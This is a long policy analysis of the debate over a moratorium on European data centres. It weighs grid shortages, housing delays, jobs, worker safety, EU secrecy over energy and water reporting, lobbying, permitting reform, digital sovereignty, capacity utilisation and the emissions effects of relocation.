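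In 2022 the grid ran out of capacity in this way in the west London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow. The Greater London Authority, the mayor's administration, warned housebuilders that they might not get electricity until 2030. It thought a "rapid influx" of data centres might be the reason, according to the BBC's *New homes may be delayed by power grid capacity*. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, later held an inquiry. In its introduction to the subject, *Can London's energy grid support new housing and economic growth?*, the Assembly attributes the shortage largely to data centres along the M4 motorway and expects grid upgrades by 2037.

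The coalition's website says new homes are delayed or "left empty", and cites the report that an Assembly committee published after this inquiry in December 2025. The committee's summary, *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (London Assembly, 2025), supports the claim about delays. It calls data centres a key factor and describes a temporary halt to new housing developments. But it gives no number of finished homes that stood empty, and says short-term fixes had allowed more than 12,000 homes to connect by early 2025.

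One of these fixes lets a housing development start with a small grid connection and enlarge it each year. The business group West London Business said in the London Assembly's *Written evidence for Planning and Regeneration Committee* (2025) that this unblocked almost 8,000 homes. The group still expected London to miss its housing targets, because much of the new grid capacity in the west of the city will not be ready until 2036 or later. The delays in London are real, but officials and grid companies have so far shortened most of them without stopping data centres.

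### The 30,000 homes in Amsterdam

Geef Tegengas, one of the groups behind the occupation in Amsterdam, says that Microsoft's data centre will delay the construction of 30,000 homes, as Turki reported. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* traces the number to a letter from the city's executive about a citywide grid shortage, so Geef Tegengas has attributed the effects of the whole shortage to one site. At the time, 591 customers were waiting for a new or larger connection. The shortage also prevented the construction of fifty schools and nurseries and the renovation of another fifty.

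But the site does take up a lot of capacity. Its three towers have a combined connection of 99 MW, according to a government answer to MPs, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The 78 MW in press reports is probably the IT load. A new home with electric heating adds perhaps 2 to 4 kilowatts to peak demand, so 99 MW could supply roughly 25,000 to 50,000 homes if the local cables and transformers could carry it. The housing minister, who wrote the answer, acknowledged that the data centre leaves less capacity for other projects.

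The minister also said the government could not give the capacity to housing because the developer had contracted for it before the operator declared the grid full, probably around 2019, when no priority rules existed. Since April 2024, Dutch rules have put housing ahead of commercial data centres in the queue. Amsterdam's city government told the energy regulator that these rules had already brought power to schools, housing projects and refugee shelters, but it expects the grid to remain full until at least 2031.

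A pause on new data centres would therefore free little capacity for homes in Amsterdam, because new applications already rank behind housing. To free much more, the authorities would have to take contracted capacity away from projects such as Microsoft's and probably pay compensation. A pause could save land in the longer term, though. The municipality estimated in a planning document that limiting data centres could mean building three fewer substations, each needing about 7,000 square metres.

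Grid shortages also hold up housing where data centres are not the main cause. In Eindhoven, which is not a major data centre hub, 62,000 homes may not be built because the grid lacks capacity, slightly more than in Almere and Amsterdam together (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Electric cars, heat pumps and factories need capacity too, and grid operators have not expanded the grid fast enough for any of them. The larger Dutch cities warned parliament in a letter in April 2026 that housing projects that missed that year's waiting list would probably have to wait for grid expansion (G4 en G40, *Commissiedebat netcongestie*, 2026).

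### Jobs, taxes and subsidies

A data centre provides many jobs during construction but few once it is running. A single building site can have up to 2,000 workers, according to *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026). By contrast, Google's and Microsoft's data centres at Agriport A7, a business park in the Dutch province of North Holland, together employed 530 full-time workers in early 2022, including 135 security staff at Microsoft.

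AlgorithmWatch's *Infrastructure or Intrusion?* notes that the business park had projected 1,500 to 2,000 jobs two years earlier. Greenhouses in the same park employed 2,450 people. The number of data centre jobs may have grown since, because Microsoft bought another 50 hectares in the area at the end of 2025.

Data centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. The Amsterdam campus costs €1 billion. Even if it employed as many people as all the data centres at Agriport combined, each job would require almost €2 million of investment, and there would be fewer than seven jobs per megawatt of IT load. It will probably employ far fewer people than that.

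The industry prefers to cite its wider contribution to the economy. In its evidence to the London Assembly, techUK put this at £4.7 billion a year for British data centres, about 0.2% of the national economy. It expects another £44 billion over ten years if capacity grows faster than it has recently. Banks, hospitals and schools also depend on data centres, as the Dutch data centre association pointed out after the occupation in Amsterdam. But a hospital can often use servers in another region, so people living next to a data centre do not necessarily benefit more than anyone else.

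Local tax income depends on national rules. In Germany, a company with sites in several towns pays its trade tax to them mainly according to where it pays wages, so a data centre with few employees brings its host town little. Swedish municipalities rely mostly on their residents' income tax, so such a data centre brings them little too. Ireland earns a great deal from the tech sector as a whole, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*, but most of that comes from company profits and well-paid office staff rather than from the server halls.

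Companies also make voluntary contributions. Microsoft (2025) says it has given almost $7 million to communities around Middenmeer, the village next to Agriport, since 2018. That is about $1 million a year, which is small compared with the billions such sites cost.

The coalition says data centres receive "huge amounts of public subsidies" but gives no total. The discounts in Sweden and Ireland show that public support exists. Its size across Europe is harder to estimate, because a low tax rate for all heavy users, like the Dutch one, counts as a subsidy under some definitions but not others.

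### Conditions on building sites

Microsoft says in *Growing together* that its construction work has boosted the economy around the Swedish towns of Sandviken and Gävle, partly by employing local builders. But many of the people who build European data centres are migrants working for subcontractors. Investigate Europe and Tech Policy Press spent five months investigating their conditions in Sweden, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. They found serious injuries, squalid housing, unpaid wages and an unreported infectious outbreak.

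In the worst case that McNamara and Daalder describe, a Romanian electrical tester was burned over 12% of his body at a Google site in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, in March 2026. He had already worked almost ten hours when a manager asked for two more tests, and he did not fetch his protective suit because people were waiting. Managers had told him the cables were dead, but they were live. Belgian labour inspectors found no wrongdoing, although the tester says they never interviewed him. Google replied that it requires suppliers to follow labour law and provide safe conditions.

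Trade unions in seven countries told reporters that they had difficulty getting onto some data centre sites. *Kritik mot säkerheten på svenska datacenterbyggen* (Gasslander, 2026) reports that Swedish safety inspectors have looked into more than 50 cases at data centre sites in five years. Some workers in Gävle put in 50 or 60 hours a week without overtime or holiday pay.

On 25 October, five days before the investigation came out, about fifty workers in Gävle voted unanimously for a collective agreement with Benbau, one of the contractors building Microsoft's data centres there. Benbau also agreed to pay 15 million kronor (about €1.35 million) in back wages, according to direkte aktion's *Syndikalistische Bauarbeiter:innen stimmten für historischen Tarifvertrag* (2026). *Syndikalisterna tecknar historiskt kollektivavtal för migrantarbetare vid serverhallsbygge*, from the union SAC Syndikalisterna,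 describes it as the first Swedish agreement written by and for migrant workers, with particular weight on longer leave in their home countries.

These cases are well documented, with pay slips, photographs and health records, but they do not show that data centre sites are worse than other building sites. Construction is the most dangerous industry in the EU and accounted for 776 deaths in 2024. A moratorium would end the abuses on data centre sites only by ending the jobs, and subcontractors could move their workers to other projects, such as warehouses. More inspections, access for unions and liability for subcontractors would help workers on all building sites.

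### Noise, exhaust, heat and green land

Cooling fans run day and night, so neighbours hear them most when everything else is quiet. The World Health Organization recommended in 2009 that average noise outside homes at night stay below 40 decibels, roughly the level of a library. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels, while doubling the distance from them takes off about 6, so moving a data centre a few hundred metres away can make a large difference. Authorities can also relax their own rules, as the province of North Holland did when it allowed Microsoft's site in Amsterdam to depart from the plan that shares out permitted noise in the area. That site is in a port, where the exemption matters less than it would in a Dublin suburb such as Clondalkin.

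Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and soot, but most run only during tests and power cuts. Adam Eaton, the head of Virtus, told MPs that British operators must report to the authorities how often they run their generators and what the generators emit. Eaton did not know how often Virtus tests its own. Gas plants that power a data centre all year would pollute the air much more. The coalition says neighbours suffer more respiratory disease, but it gives no source.

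A data centre that draws 100 MW gives off heat equal to 100 watts per square metre when spread over a square kilometre, about the yearly average that England receives from the sun. Wind carries much of the heat away, so the effect on the neighbourhood has to be measured. Slough, west of London, has more than 40 data centres, and an MP cited reports that such clusters can be 2 to 9 degrees hotter than other areas. A 9-degree difference would be extraordinary for air temperature, but roofs and paved ground can differ from their surroundings by that much. Eaton admitted that Virtus had not surveyed the area and said that operators have no duty to report such effects.

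Some of the heat can be useful. The Amsterdam site must be able to supply it to a heating plant planned across the street, a condition that followed from the province's rules for data centres. But homes need little heating in summer, when residents most want to be rid of the heat.

The loss of green land is easier to document. Around Iver, west of London, authorities have permitted five data centres, all on protected Green Belt land and two of them on appeal, according to the Colne Valley Regional Park's evidence to the London Assembly. The park's trustees asked why developers could not use a former car factory in Swindon instead. In Saunderton, north-west of London, Virtus is building a £1.4 billion data centre on an old industrial site that had been derelict for 15 years. Planning authorities could insist on former industrial sites more often without stopping construction altogether.

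Residents may still object to a well-designed data centre if they think it won't benefit them. Dylan Bakker, who opposes a planned Equinix data centre in the south-east of Amsterdam, said it has "zero benefits for the neighbourhood" (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The city wants to build 8,000 homes in the same district.

### Objections to AI itself

The coalition's complaints about mental health, surveillance and military use are about how people use computers, which a building freeze would affect only indirectly. Companies could run a harmful chatbot or a surveillance system on existing servers, or on new ones outside Europe. Max Schulze says Dutch data centres use only about 30% of their capacity, which suggests that there is room.

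A freeze would not give governments control over existing servers either. The Dutch government told MPs that data centre customers do not have to disclose what they use the centres for, and that it does not know what Microsoft will run in Amsterdam. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled services that Israel's defence ministry was using in breach of its terms. It did this without closing a data centre.

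Mining is part of the supply chain for chips, so a pause would reduce it only if it lowered worldwide demand for them. While chips are scarce, manufacturers can sell the ones Europe does not buy to customers elsewhere. Existing data centres would also keep replacing their hardware every few years.

Mekic offers a better argument for linking construction to use, which is that building more data centres makes AI cheaper, so more people use it. A long pause could therefore make AI more expensive and discourage some uses. But the price would rise for hospitals as well as arms manufacturers, and the arms manufacturers may well be better able to pay.

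## Secrecy and public participation

Campaigners say authorities do not weigh the drawbacks of data centres properly, because operators keep their figures secret, lobby for favourable rules and now stand to get faster permits. They are largely right about secrecy, but the case against faster permits depends on details the EU has yet to settle.

### Information, a say and a court

The Aarhus Convention is a treaty that gives the public rights in environmental matters. The EU joined in 2005, and all its member states are also parties. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Residents can comment on certain large projects while all options are still open, and the authority must take their comments into account. They can also go to court if the authority breaks these rules. They have no veto, so the authority can still approve a project after considering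 their objections.

Residents usually take part in decisions about a data centre through an environmental impact assessment. The developer describes the likely effects, the public has at least 30 days to comment, and the authority then decides and publishes its reasons. Not every member state requires such an assessment for data centres, but the convention can still apply to a site because of its backup generators. It covers combustion plants with a heat input of 50 MW or more, and diesel generators that can supply 100 MW of electricity have a heat input of about 250 MW.

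In Luxembourg, an environmental group used this procedure to file a 30-page objection to a Google data centre planned in Bissen. The assessment put the site's PUE at 1.3, while Google's data centres average 1.09 worldwide, according to Chronicle.lu's *Environmental Movement Technical Criticism on Google Data Centre Confirmed* (2026). Per unit of computing, Bissen would use more than three times as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as an average Google site. The group could make this argument only because both figures were public.

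The Irish groups that took the 2025 grid connection policy to court argue that it conflicts with the country's climate law, as Handzel (2026) reports in *Legal challenge could stall Irish data centre roll-out*. Suing the EU is harder, because its courts hear cases from individuals and associations only if a measure affects them directly. The committee that oversees the convention has found five times that the EU breached the rules on participation and access to courts, according to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*.

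### What operators must report

Since a 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity have had to report their environmental performance to a European database. The required data include total energy consumption, the amount and type of renewable energy, water use (with drinking water listed separately), the temperature and reuse of waste heat, and the refrigerants in the cooling system.

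The directive also requires operators to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets. Many do not, including the operators of about three quarters of the large data centres in the Netherlands.

The public cannot get figures for individual sites from the database instead. Article 5(5) of Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which contains the detailed reporting rules, requires the Commission and the member states to keep these figures confidential. The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and the EU. It can see all the data, and each government can see the data for centres on its own territory.

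The totals are not very informative either, because most operators have not reported. Only 36% of the data centres covered by the rules, about 770, had done so by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of their data reliable, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission's total for 2025 was 20.7 TWh of electricity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*), between a quarter and a little over a third of the 58 to 78 TWh in other estimates. The Commission also reported increases of 26% in electricity use and 52% in water use, but some of that growth may come from more operators reporting.

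### How the figures became confidential

In December 2023 the Commission circulated draft reporting rules that provided for publication "in aggregated form". In early 2024 Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE proposed the same new article, which classified all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential. The Commission's final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word.

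The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. A spokesperson also rejected the accusation of copying, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission is right that its first draft did not provide for publishing site-level figures. But under that draft a resident or journalist could still have requested them under freedom of information law, and an authority would have had to consider the request. The new article was meant to block access through such requests. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of their duty to keep the figures confidential.

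Microsoft argued for its proposal by saying that competitors could use figures on electricity and data traffic to see where the market is growing, and that attackers could use bandwidth figures to work out how much traffic would overwhelm a site. The security argument is plausible for bandwidth but hardly applies to annual water use, so the Commission could have protected some indicators and released others. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, written by barristers, notes that the Commission relied only on commercial interests and not on the convention's exception for public security. It also notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and papers, and that it did not make other changes Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE asked for.

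Sources close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason for secrecy, that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But reporting is compulsory, and nearly two thirds of operators failed to report even with the guarantee of secrecy. Fines would be a more direct way to make them comply.

### The complaint by Lighthouse Reports

For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and asked the Commission for a sample. They describe the result as a "wall of silence". Papaevangelou, whose earlier request had met with objections about commercial confidentiality, asked the Commission, as a compromise, for site-level figures without the sites' names. Anonymous data would help researchers but would not tell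 residents about a specific data centre near them.

On 30 September 2026 Lighthouse Reports announced a complaint to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) accuses the Commission of violating the rights to information, participation and access to justice.

The complaint's argument about the right to information is strong. The convention lets authorities withhold commercial information, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010, in case C-266/09, that authorities must weigh these interests in each case. A general rule may set criteria for this weighing but may not replace it. In a case about Slovak nuclear power, the Compliance Committee found that a country may not declare whole categories of environmental information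 unconditionally secret. Article 5(5) does much the same for data centres. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who sat on the committee for 19 years, could not recall a comparable case.

Operators would not necessarily have to release everything. The convention protects public access most strongly for information on emissions, and electricity and water consumption are not emissions in the ordinary sense. An authority would have to weigh the interests for and against disclosing these figures, and could find a good reason to withhold some of them.

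The argument about participation is less direct, because the database covers data centres already running, while residents comment on planned ones. Residents could still use it to check a developer's promises against its existing sites. Secrecy is a more immediate problem for the Commission's public consultation on minimum performance standards for data centres. The consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*. The Commission will base the standards on the reported data, so the public has to comment without seeing the site-level figures behind them.

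The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint was admissible, which is only the first step. An earlier complaint, about the public's right to challenge state aid decisions, was made in 2015. The committee issued its findings in March 2021, according to a Council of the EU document, and *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that the EU changed its rules in 2025. If the data centre case took as long, the law would change in about 2036, several years after the EU wants to have tripled its capacity.

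The committee also cannot annul EU law, and Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* calls the committee's workload unprecedented. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg accuse the EU and the United Kingdom of trying to weaken the convention's compliance bodies at a meeting of its parties in November 2025. Someone whose request the Commission has refused may get a quicker result by going to the EU's General Court and arguing that the clause is invalid.

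### A label instead of figures

As a partial remedy, the Commission published a rating scheme in September 2026 that will grade individual data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power, starting in summer 2027. The grades are based on ratios, not total consumption. A 200 MW data centre and a 5 MW one that both have a PUE of 1.2 would score the same on that measure, although the larger one would use 40 times as much electricity at the same load. The label will help customers choose an efficient operator, but water companies need to know how many litres a site will take on a hot day, which a ratio does not show.

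The technology industry also dislikes the scheme. Peters (2026), writing for the industry association CCIA in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, complains that it ignores differences between sites and regions. Lighthouse Reports calls this opposition a "phoney war", because the scheme contains most of the exemptions the industry lobbied for.

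Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that in May 2026 a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission to drop the confidentiality clause, which they called unlawful. The new regulation keeps the clause, again as Article 5(5). WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged the Parliament to object before the 9 November deadline. But the Parliament can only accept or reject such a regulation as a whole, so an objection would have stopped the label as well as the confidentiality clause.

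### The 367 lobbying meetings

The Commission held 367 recorded lobbying meetings on data centre policy before it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies (cited in Turki, 2026, *Too Fast, Too Big*). A related analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory found that business interests accounted for almost 94% of the meetings on data centre rules between December 2024 and October 2026 (cited in Moravanský, 2026, *Fosilní a technologické firmy lobbují za datacentra na plyn, ukazuje analýza*).

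Both analyses draw on the Commission's published records of meetings. Since the beginning of 2025, managers have had to publish their meetings, as commissioners and their closest staff do, so the records are fairly broad. They don't include phone calls, chance conversations, meetings with junior officials or lobbying of national governments. A researcher also has to decide from a short description whether a meeting was about data centres, and a meeting that touched on them briefly counts as much as one entirely about them. Corporate Europe Observatory supports the moratorium campaign, which is a reason to check its choices, and anyone can do so because the records are public.

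By this count, companies had far more access than environmental groups or residents, but the count does not measure how much influence that access gave them. Officials who regulate an industry need technical information from it, and companies can afford more lobbyists than charities can. The Commission also held a consultation that anyone could answer.

The confidentiality clause is unusually good evidence of corporate influence because its wording is nearly identical to what companies asked for. The evidence on permits is weaker. In October 2025 Microsoft met an EU official and called for "capping deadlines", and in December the Commission proposed a law with fixed deadlines for environmental assessments. But the Commission was already trying to reduce bureaucracy for many industries, so it might have proposed the deadlines without Microsoft. American companies also did not get everything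 they wanted, since the Act would make it harder for them to sell cloud services to public bodies.

### Faster permits and the public's say

Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher who took part in the Berlin protest, told Turki that communities can make a difference during planning, and that faster permits would make this harder. In *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (2026), Wade argues that what the EU calls red tape is central to public participation under the Aarhus Convention. The Commission and the industry reply that slow permits delay data centres that Europe needs, and that authorities would still assess environmental effects.

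The 12-month limit for permits in acceleration zones does less harm than critics suggest, because it starts only once the application is complete. The separate proposal on environmental assessments would cap public consultation at 90 days, three times the current 30-day minimum, and leave the authority nine months to decide. Residents facing a complicated project would lose time where consultations now run longer than 90 days. Ioannis Agapakis, a lawyer at the environmental law group ClientEarth, warned Schmidt and Joyner that people might then miss serious problems, and that authorities could approve projects with legal flaws.

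The greater risk for residents is that the main decision would come before they know what will be built. Suppose a government designates a zone in 2028 for data centres of up to 300 MW. Residents can comment on the location, the grid and the total construction. In 2030 a developer applies to build a 250 MW data centre with evaporative cooling. By then the baseline permit authorises data centres in the zone, and the time limit for challenging it in court has probably passed. In Ireland, for example, people normally have eight weeks to challenge a planning decision.

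How much influence residents could still have in 2030 depends on which permits the developer needs. The generators would presumably still need their own permit, with public consultation. But that consultation would cover exhaust fumes and noise, and would come too late for residents to influence whether a large data centre should be there at all.

Early consultation also has an advantage, because a government can move a zone more easily than a developer can move a project after buying the land. The convention requires participation while all options are open. As proposed, the Act keeps environmental assessment but does not guarantee that residents can comment on the actual data centre. The Parliament and the Council could keep early consultation and add this guarantee by requiring another consultation on each large project in a zone.

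The claim that safeguards remain is thus correct on procedure but weaker on substance, because the Act sets no limits on water or energy use. A leaked draft would not make new green commitments compulsory either, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

### Whether disclosure would be enough

The secrecy could end without a moratorium. The Commission already holds the figures operators have reported and could publish most of them after amending a single paragraph. Diego Solier, a conservative MEP who works on the EU's expansion plans, has said that transparency "should be the starting point", according to Stanciuc.

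Where national law allows, planning authorities could act without waiting for the EU. They could refuse to process an application until the developer has published the expected electricity and water use, the cooling method, and actual figures from its existing sites. Unlike a moratorium, this would stop only developers who refuse to disclose this information.

Disclosure about individual sites would not settle how many data centres a country needs. A council can judge whether one site uses too much water, but it cannot decide how much of the national electricity supply should go to AI. Beyond Fossil Fuels objects in *Big tech/big threat* (2026) that no one has comprehensively assessed the economic consequences of tripling capacity or who would bear the costs. The Commission published an impact assessment, but it mainly compared ways of expanding capacity. In *EU's data centre expansion will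 fast-track profits and power*, SOMO wants the EU to reconsider how many data centres it needs and who controls them.

Governments could address this question in the national data centre strategies that the Act would require. If a strategy determines where and on what terms authorities will grant permits, EU law generally requires an environmental assessment and public consultation before the government adopts it. A short pause during the consultation would be useful, because projects approved in that time could use up the grid capacity that the strategy is supposed to allocate. Amsterdam's 2019 pause worked this way.

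## The case against a pause and the replies to it

A pause could make matters worse even if large data centres do serious harm and authorities make poor decisions about them. Industry associations, governments and some researchers believe it would. The strength of their objections depends mostly on how long a pause lasts and how much of Europe it covers.

### Dependence on American technology

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, argued in 2024 that the country's data centre capacity was growing more slowly than demand, so companies and authorities had to book cloud services abroad. It called this a creeping loss of digital sovereignty, according to heise online's *Bitkom calls for more data centers in Germany*. *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives similar reasons for building faster. The German government wants to double the country's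 capacity by 2030 and also cites sovereignty, according to *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), its reply to questions from Left Party MPs.

The argument is most convincing for organisations that want to leave an American cloud company. A hospital that wants to stop using Microsoft's cloud needs a European provider, and that provider needs somewhere to put its servers. Few data centre halls in the main markets are vacant. Under a freeze, companies would keep the space they have. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominate the cloud market, so a long pause could protect them from new competitors.

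Campaigners reply that American companies would own or rent much of what Europe builds. There seem to be no published data on who owns the planned capacity. The German government told the MPs that it has no complete list of data centres planned or under construction, and that companies gave it some of its information in confidence.

The closest available figure is the Commission's forecast that the large providers will account for 65% of European demand by 2028. If the same share applied to the 18 GW needed to triple EU capacity, these companies would use about 12 GW and everyone else about 6 GW. So the campaigners are probably right about most of the new capacity. But a general freeze would also stop the other 6 GW, which is two thirds of what the whole EU has now.

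Locating data centres in Europe does not guarantee European control either. Arka Chanda of the London School of Economics told the Environmental Audit Committee that storing and processing data at home is an important strategic need, but that local data centres alone will not solve the problem that the leading AI companies are American. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if the servers are in Europe.

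A Dutch industry representative interviewed in IO+'s *We are already losing ground* thinks a truly European alternative to American technology would take at least 10 years to develop, and possibly 20. A one-year pause would make little difference over that time, but a five-year pause could keep European providers small.

### The gap with the United States

The EU has less than a quarter of the data centre capacity of the United States, so even tripling it would not close the gap, as Turki points out. Bitkom said in 2024 that the US adds two to three times Germany's total capacity every year. Germany now has just under 3 GW, so at that rate the US would add 6 to 9 GW a year, and the top of that range would match the capacity of the whole EU. Investment in German data centres reached a record €23.5 billion in 2026, but the US and China are still extending their lead, according to Bitkom's *KI-Boom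 treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026).

Roland Berger's *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache* (2026) forecasts that worldwide data centre capacity will quadruple to as much as 340 GW by 2035 and that Europe's share will fall. If the EU tripled its capacity to 27 GW and then stopped, its share would drop from about 11% to 8%. Demand in Europe is rising. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in October 2026 that AI adoption had more than doubled in almost every strategic sector of the EU.

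However, a country can have many data centres without making good use of digital technology. Max Schulze's group Leitmotiv makes this point in *Die Rechenzentrumsstrategie sollte sich die Schaffung von wettbewerbsfähiger Rechenleistung „Made in Germany“ zum Ziel setzen* (2025), its submission on the German data centre strategy. Germany has the largest data centre capacity in the EU but was only 13th in the EU's index of digital progress. Leitmotiv argues that the cost of computing matters more than the number of data centres, and says the German provider Hetzner is up to ten times cheaper than the big American clouds.

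Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society does not think Europe is falling behind. He told Turki it was good that Europe had not followed every trend or spent money on early mistakes.

The harm a pause would do depends largely on whether Europe wants to train the largest AI models itself. Training them takes enormous numbers of chips in one place, and a pause would hurt a European company that tried to compete. Smaller, more scattered sites can run models for users. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to build data centres faster, but expects it to need them mainly to run models rather than to train the biggest ones. If the EU's needs are similar, it does not have to match American capacity.

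### How full Europe's data centres are

Turki quotes Schulze's figures of 35% of capacity in use in Germany and about 30% in the Netherlands, but gives no source for them. Leitmotiv's own submission of September 2025 gives a higher figure of 40% for the Netherlands, or 360 MW of the 900 MW installed. Leitmotiv had no data for Germany because the national register was not public, so it assumed that use there was similar.

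The German economics ministry opened the register, which includes figures for individual sites, in August 2026. The 35% may come from there, but Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch told Dachwitz (2026) in *„Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung“* that the data are grossly incomplete.

The industry has a very different figure, from an older Roland Berger flyer that put average utilisation at 84% in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, mainly because operators had sold so much space in advance. That figure measures the capacity customers have contracted for. In a data centre built for 100 MW of servers, customers might lease 84 MW, install equipment rated at 60 MW and draw 45 MW on average. The owner could then report 84% utilisation based on leased capacity, while a critic could report 45% based on average power draw.

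Leitmotiv's figure probably measures something different again. Its dashboard of Dutch sites, *Data Center Transparency*, divides the power capacity allocated to IT equipment by the buildings' total power capacity. If Leitmotiv calculated the 40% this way, even a full data centre would score well below 100%, because cooling uses part of the power. With a PUE of 1.3, the highest possible score is 77%.

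German electricity statistics allow a rough check of Schulze's 35%. Data centres and smaller IT installations used 21.3 TWh in 2025, according to the government's reply to the MPs. Dividing by the average German PUE of 1.43 leaves 14.9 TWh for the equipment, an average draw of 1.7 GW, or 57% of just under 3 GW. The 35% is therefore too low as a measure of electrical load, but it could be right for the amount of computing the servers do.

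Even busy servers rarely run at full capacity. AI training may use about 80% of server capacity, while answering users' requests often uses only 40% to 60%, according to Norris, an American researcher who studies data centres' electricity demand. Operators need spare machines for repairs and breakdowns, and new sites take time to fill.

| Measure | What it compares | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | Capacity sold or reserved, as a share of capacity on offer | 84% in five main markets (Roland Berger) |
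| Allocated power | Power allocated to IT equipment, as a share of the building's total | 40% in the Netherlands (Leitmotiv), if it used its dashboard's definition |
| Electrical load | Average draw of IT equipment, as a share of IT capacity | About 57% in Germany (calculated above) |
| Server use | Computing done, as a share of what the servers could do | 40% to 80% for AI, depending on the task (Norris) |

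Floor space is a poor guide to any of these, because AI racks draw so much power that a hall can reach the limit of its electricity supply or cooling while half the floor is empty. For the same reason, a new AI customer often cannot move into the unused part of an older data centre.

If operators could nevertheless raise the average load of the EU's 9 GW to 80%, the gain would depend on the current load. An increase from Schulze's 35% would provide 4 GW, which would cover today's estimated shortage of almost 3 GW but less than a quarter of the planned expansion. An increase from the 54% to 73% that the EU's electricity totals imply would provide only 0.6 to 2.3 GW. Underuse is therefore a good reason to doubt how urgent new construction is, but it does not show that Europe can do without new data centres if demand grows as the Commission expects.

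Leitmotiv makes a stronger point when it says that large cloud companies book data centre space long before they need it, which keeps smaller European providers out and makes demand look higher than it is. In March 2025, Microsoft cancelled reservations for 2 GW of capacity worldwide.

The data are too poor to settle the dispute. Metropoolregio Amsterdam's *Vraag en antwoord kennissessie datacenters en presentatie rapport* (2023) gave four figures for the peak power of data centres around the city, ranging from 248 to 2,500 MW. One site was listed at 72 MW in a press release and 54 MW in the researchers' list, while its tenant claimed 3 MW in a bankruptcy filing.

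Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reports that the two companies have kept the electricity use of their Dutch data centres secret, and that the responsible agency received blank forms or no data. Any Dutch average may therefore leave out some of the largest sites.

Grid operators could do much better, because they meter every large customer. UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the surrounding regions, compares data centres' half-hourly consumption with the maximum their connections allow. A minister told the Tweede Kamer that Dutch grid operators also have such data for individual sites, but are not allowed to publish it because it counts as commercially sensitive.

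### Where paused projects would go

Langengen argues that people will use data centres anyway, so the question is where to build them. By Langengen's figures, a data centre in Britain causes 70% lower annual emissions than one in Saudi Arabia, 43% lower than one in the US and 31% lower than one in Germany.

The Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* also puts average emissions per kilowatt-hour about a third higher in the US than in Europe. If a site drawing a steady 100 MW moved from Europe to the US, it would emit about 90,000 tonnes more CO2 a year. On these averages, a European pause would still reduce worldwide emissions unless more than three quarters of the paused computing moved to the US.

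The EU emissions cap strengthens the objection, because it offsets most of a European data centre's emissions. Most American power stations have no such cap, so the same 100 MW site could add its full 360,000 tonnes there. If the European cap holds, almost any move to the US raises worldwide emissions.

How many projects would move depends on what they are for. Adam Eaton, the head of Virtus, said that many customers want to be close to their users, but that AI has created demand for sites far from big cities. Chanda cited grid planners' scenarios in which only about 20% of the data centres expected in Britain could move in response to price signals, even within the country. KPMG's *Data centres between billion euro investments and capital outflow* argues that data protection law, industrial demand and Frankfurt's internet exchange tie a basic level of investment to Germany.

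Rules do influence the rest. Eaton believes Britain's lighter regulation of AI has attracted American cloud companies. In the Netherlands, where space and grid capacity are scarce, companies including ASML and Booking have moved computing to Germany, France and elsewhere, according to the industry representative in IO+. In *European data centre growth is shifting*, Voskuil-Geerlings (2026) reports for the property company Cushman & Wakefield that investment is moving from Amsterdam to other European hubs, while interest in Groningen, in the north of the country, is growing.

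A pause in one country would mostly shift projects to its neighbours, as Singapore's pause shifted them to Johor. Such moves do not always increase emissions. A project that moved from the Netherlands to France would use much cleaner electricity, while one that moved to Germany would use dirtier electricity. A Europe-wide moratorium would prevent shifts between European countries, but the projects that can move would then have to leave Europe.

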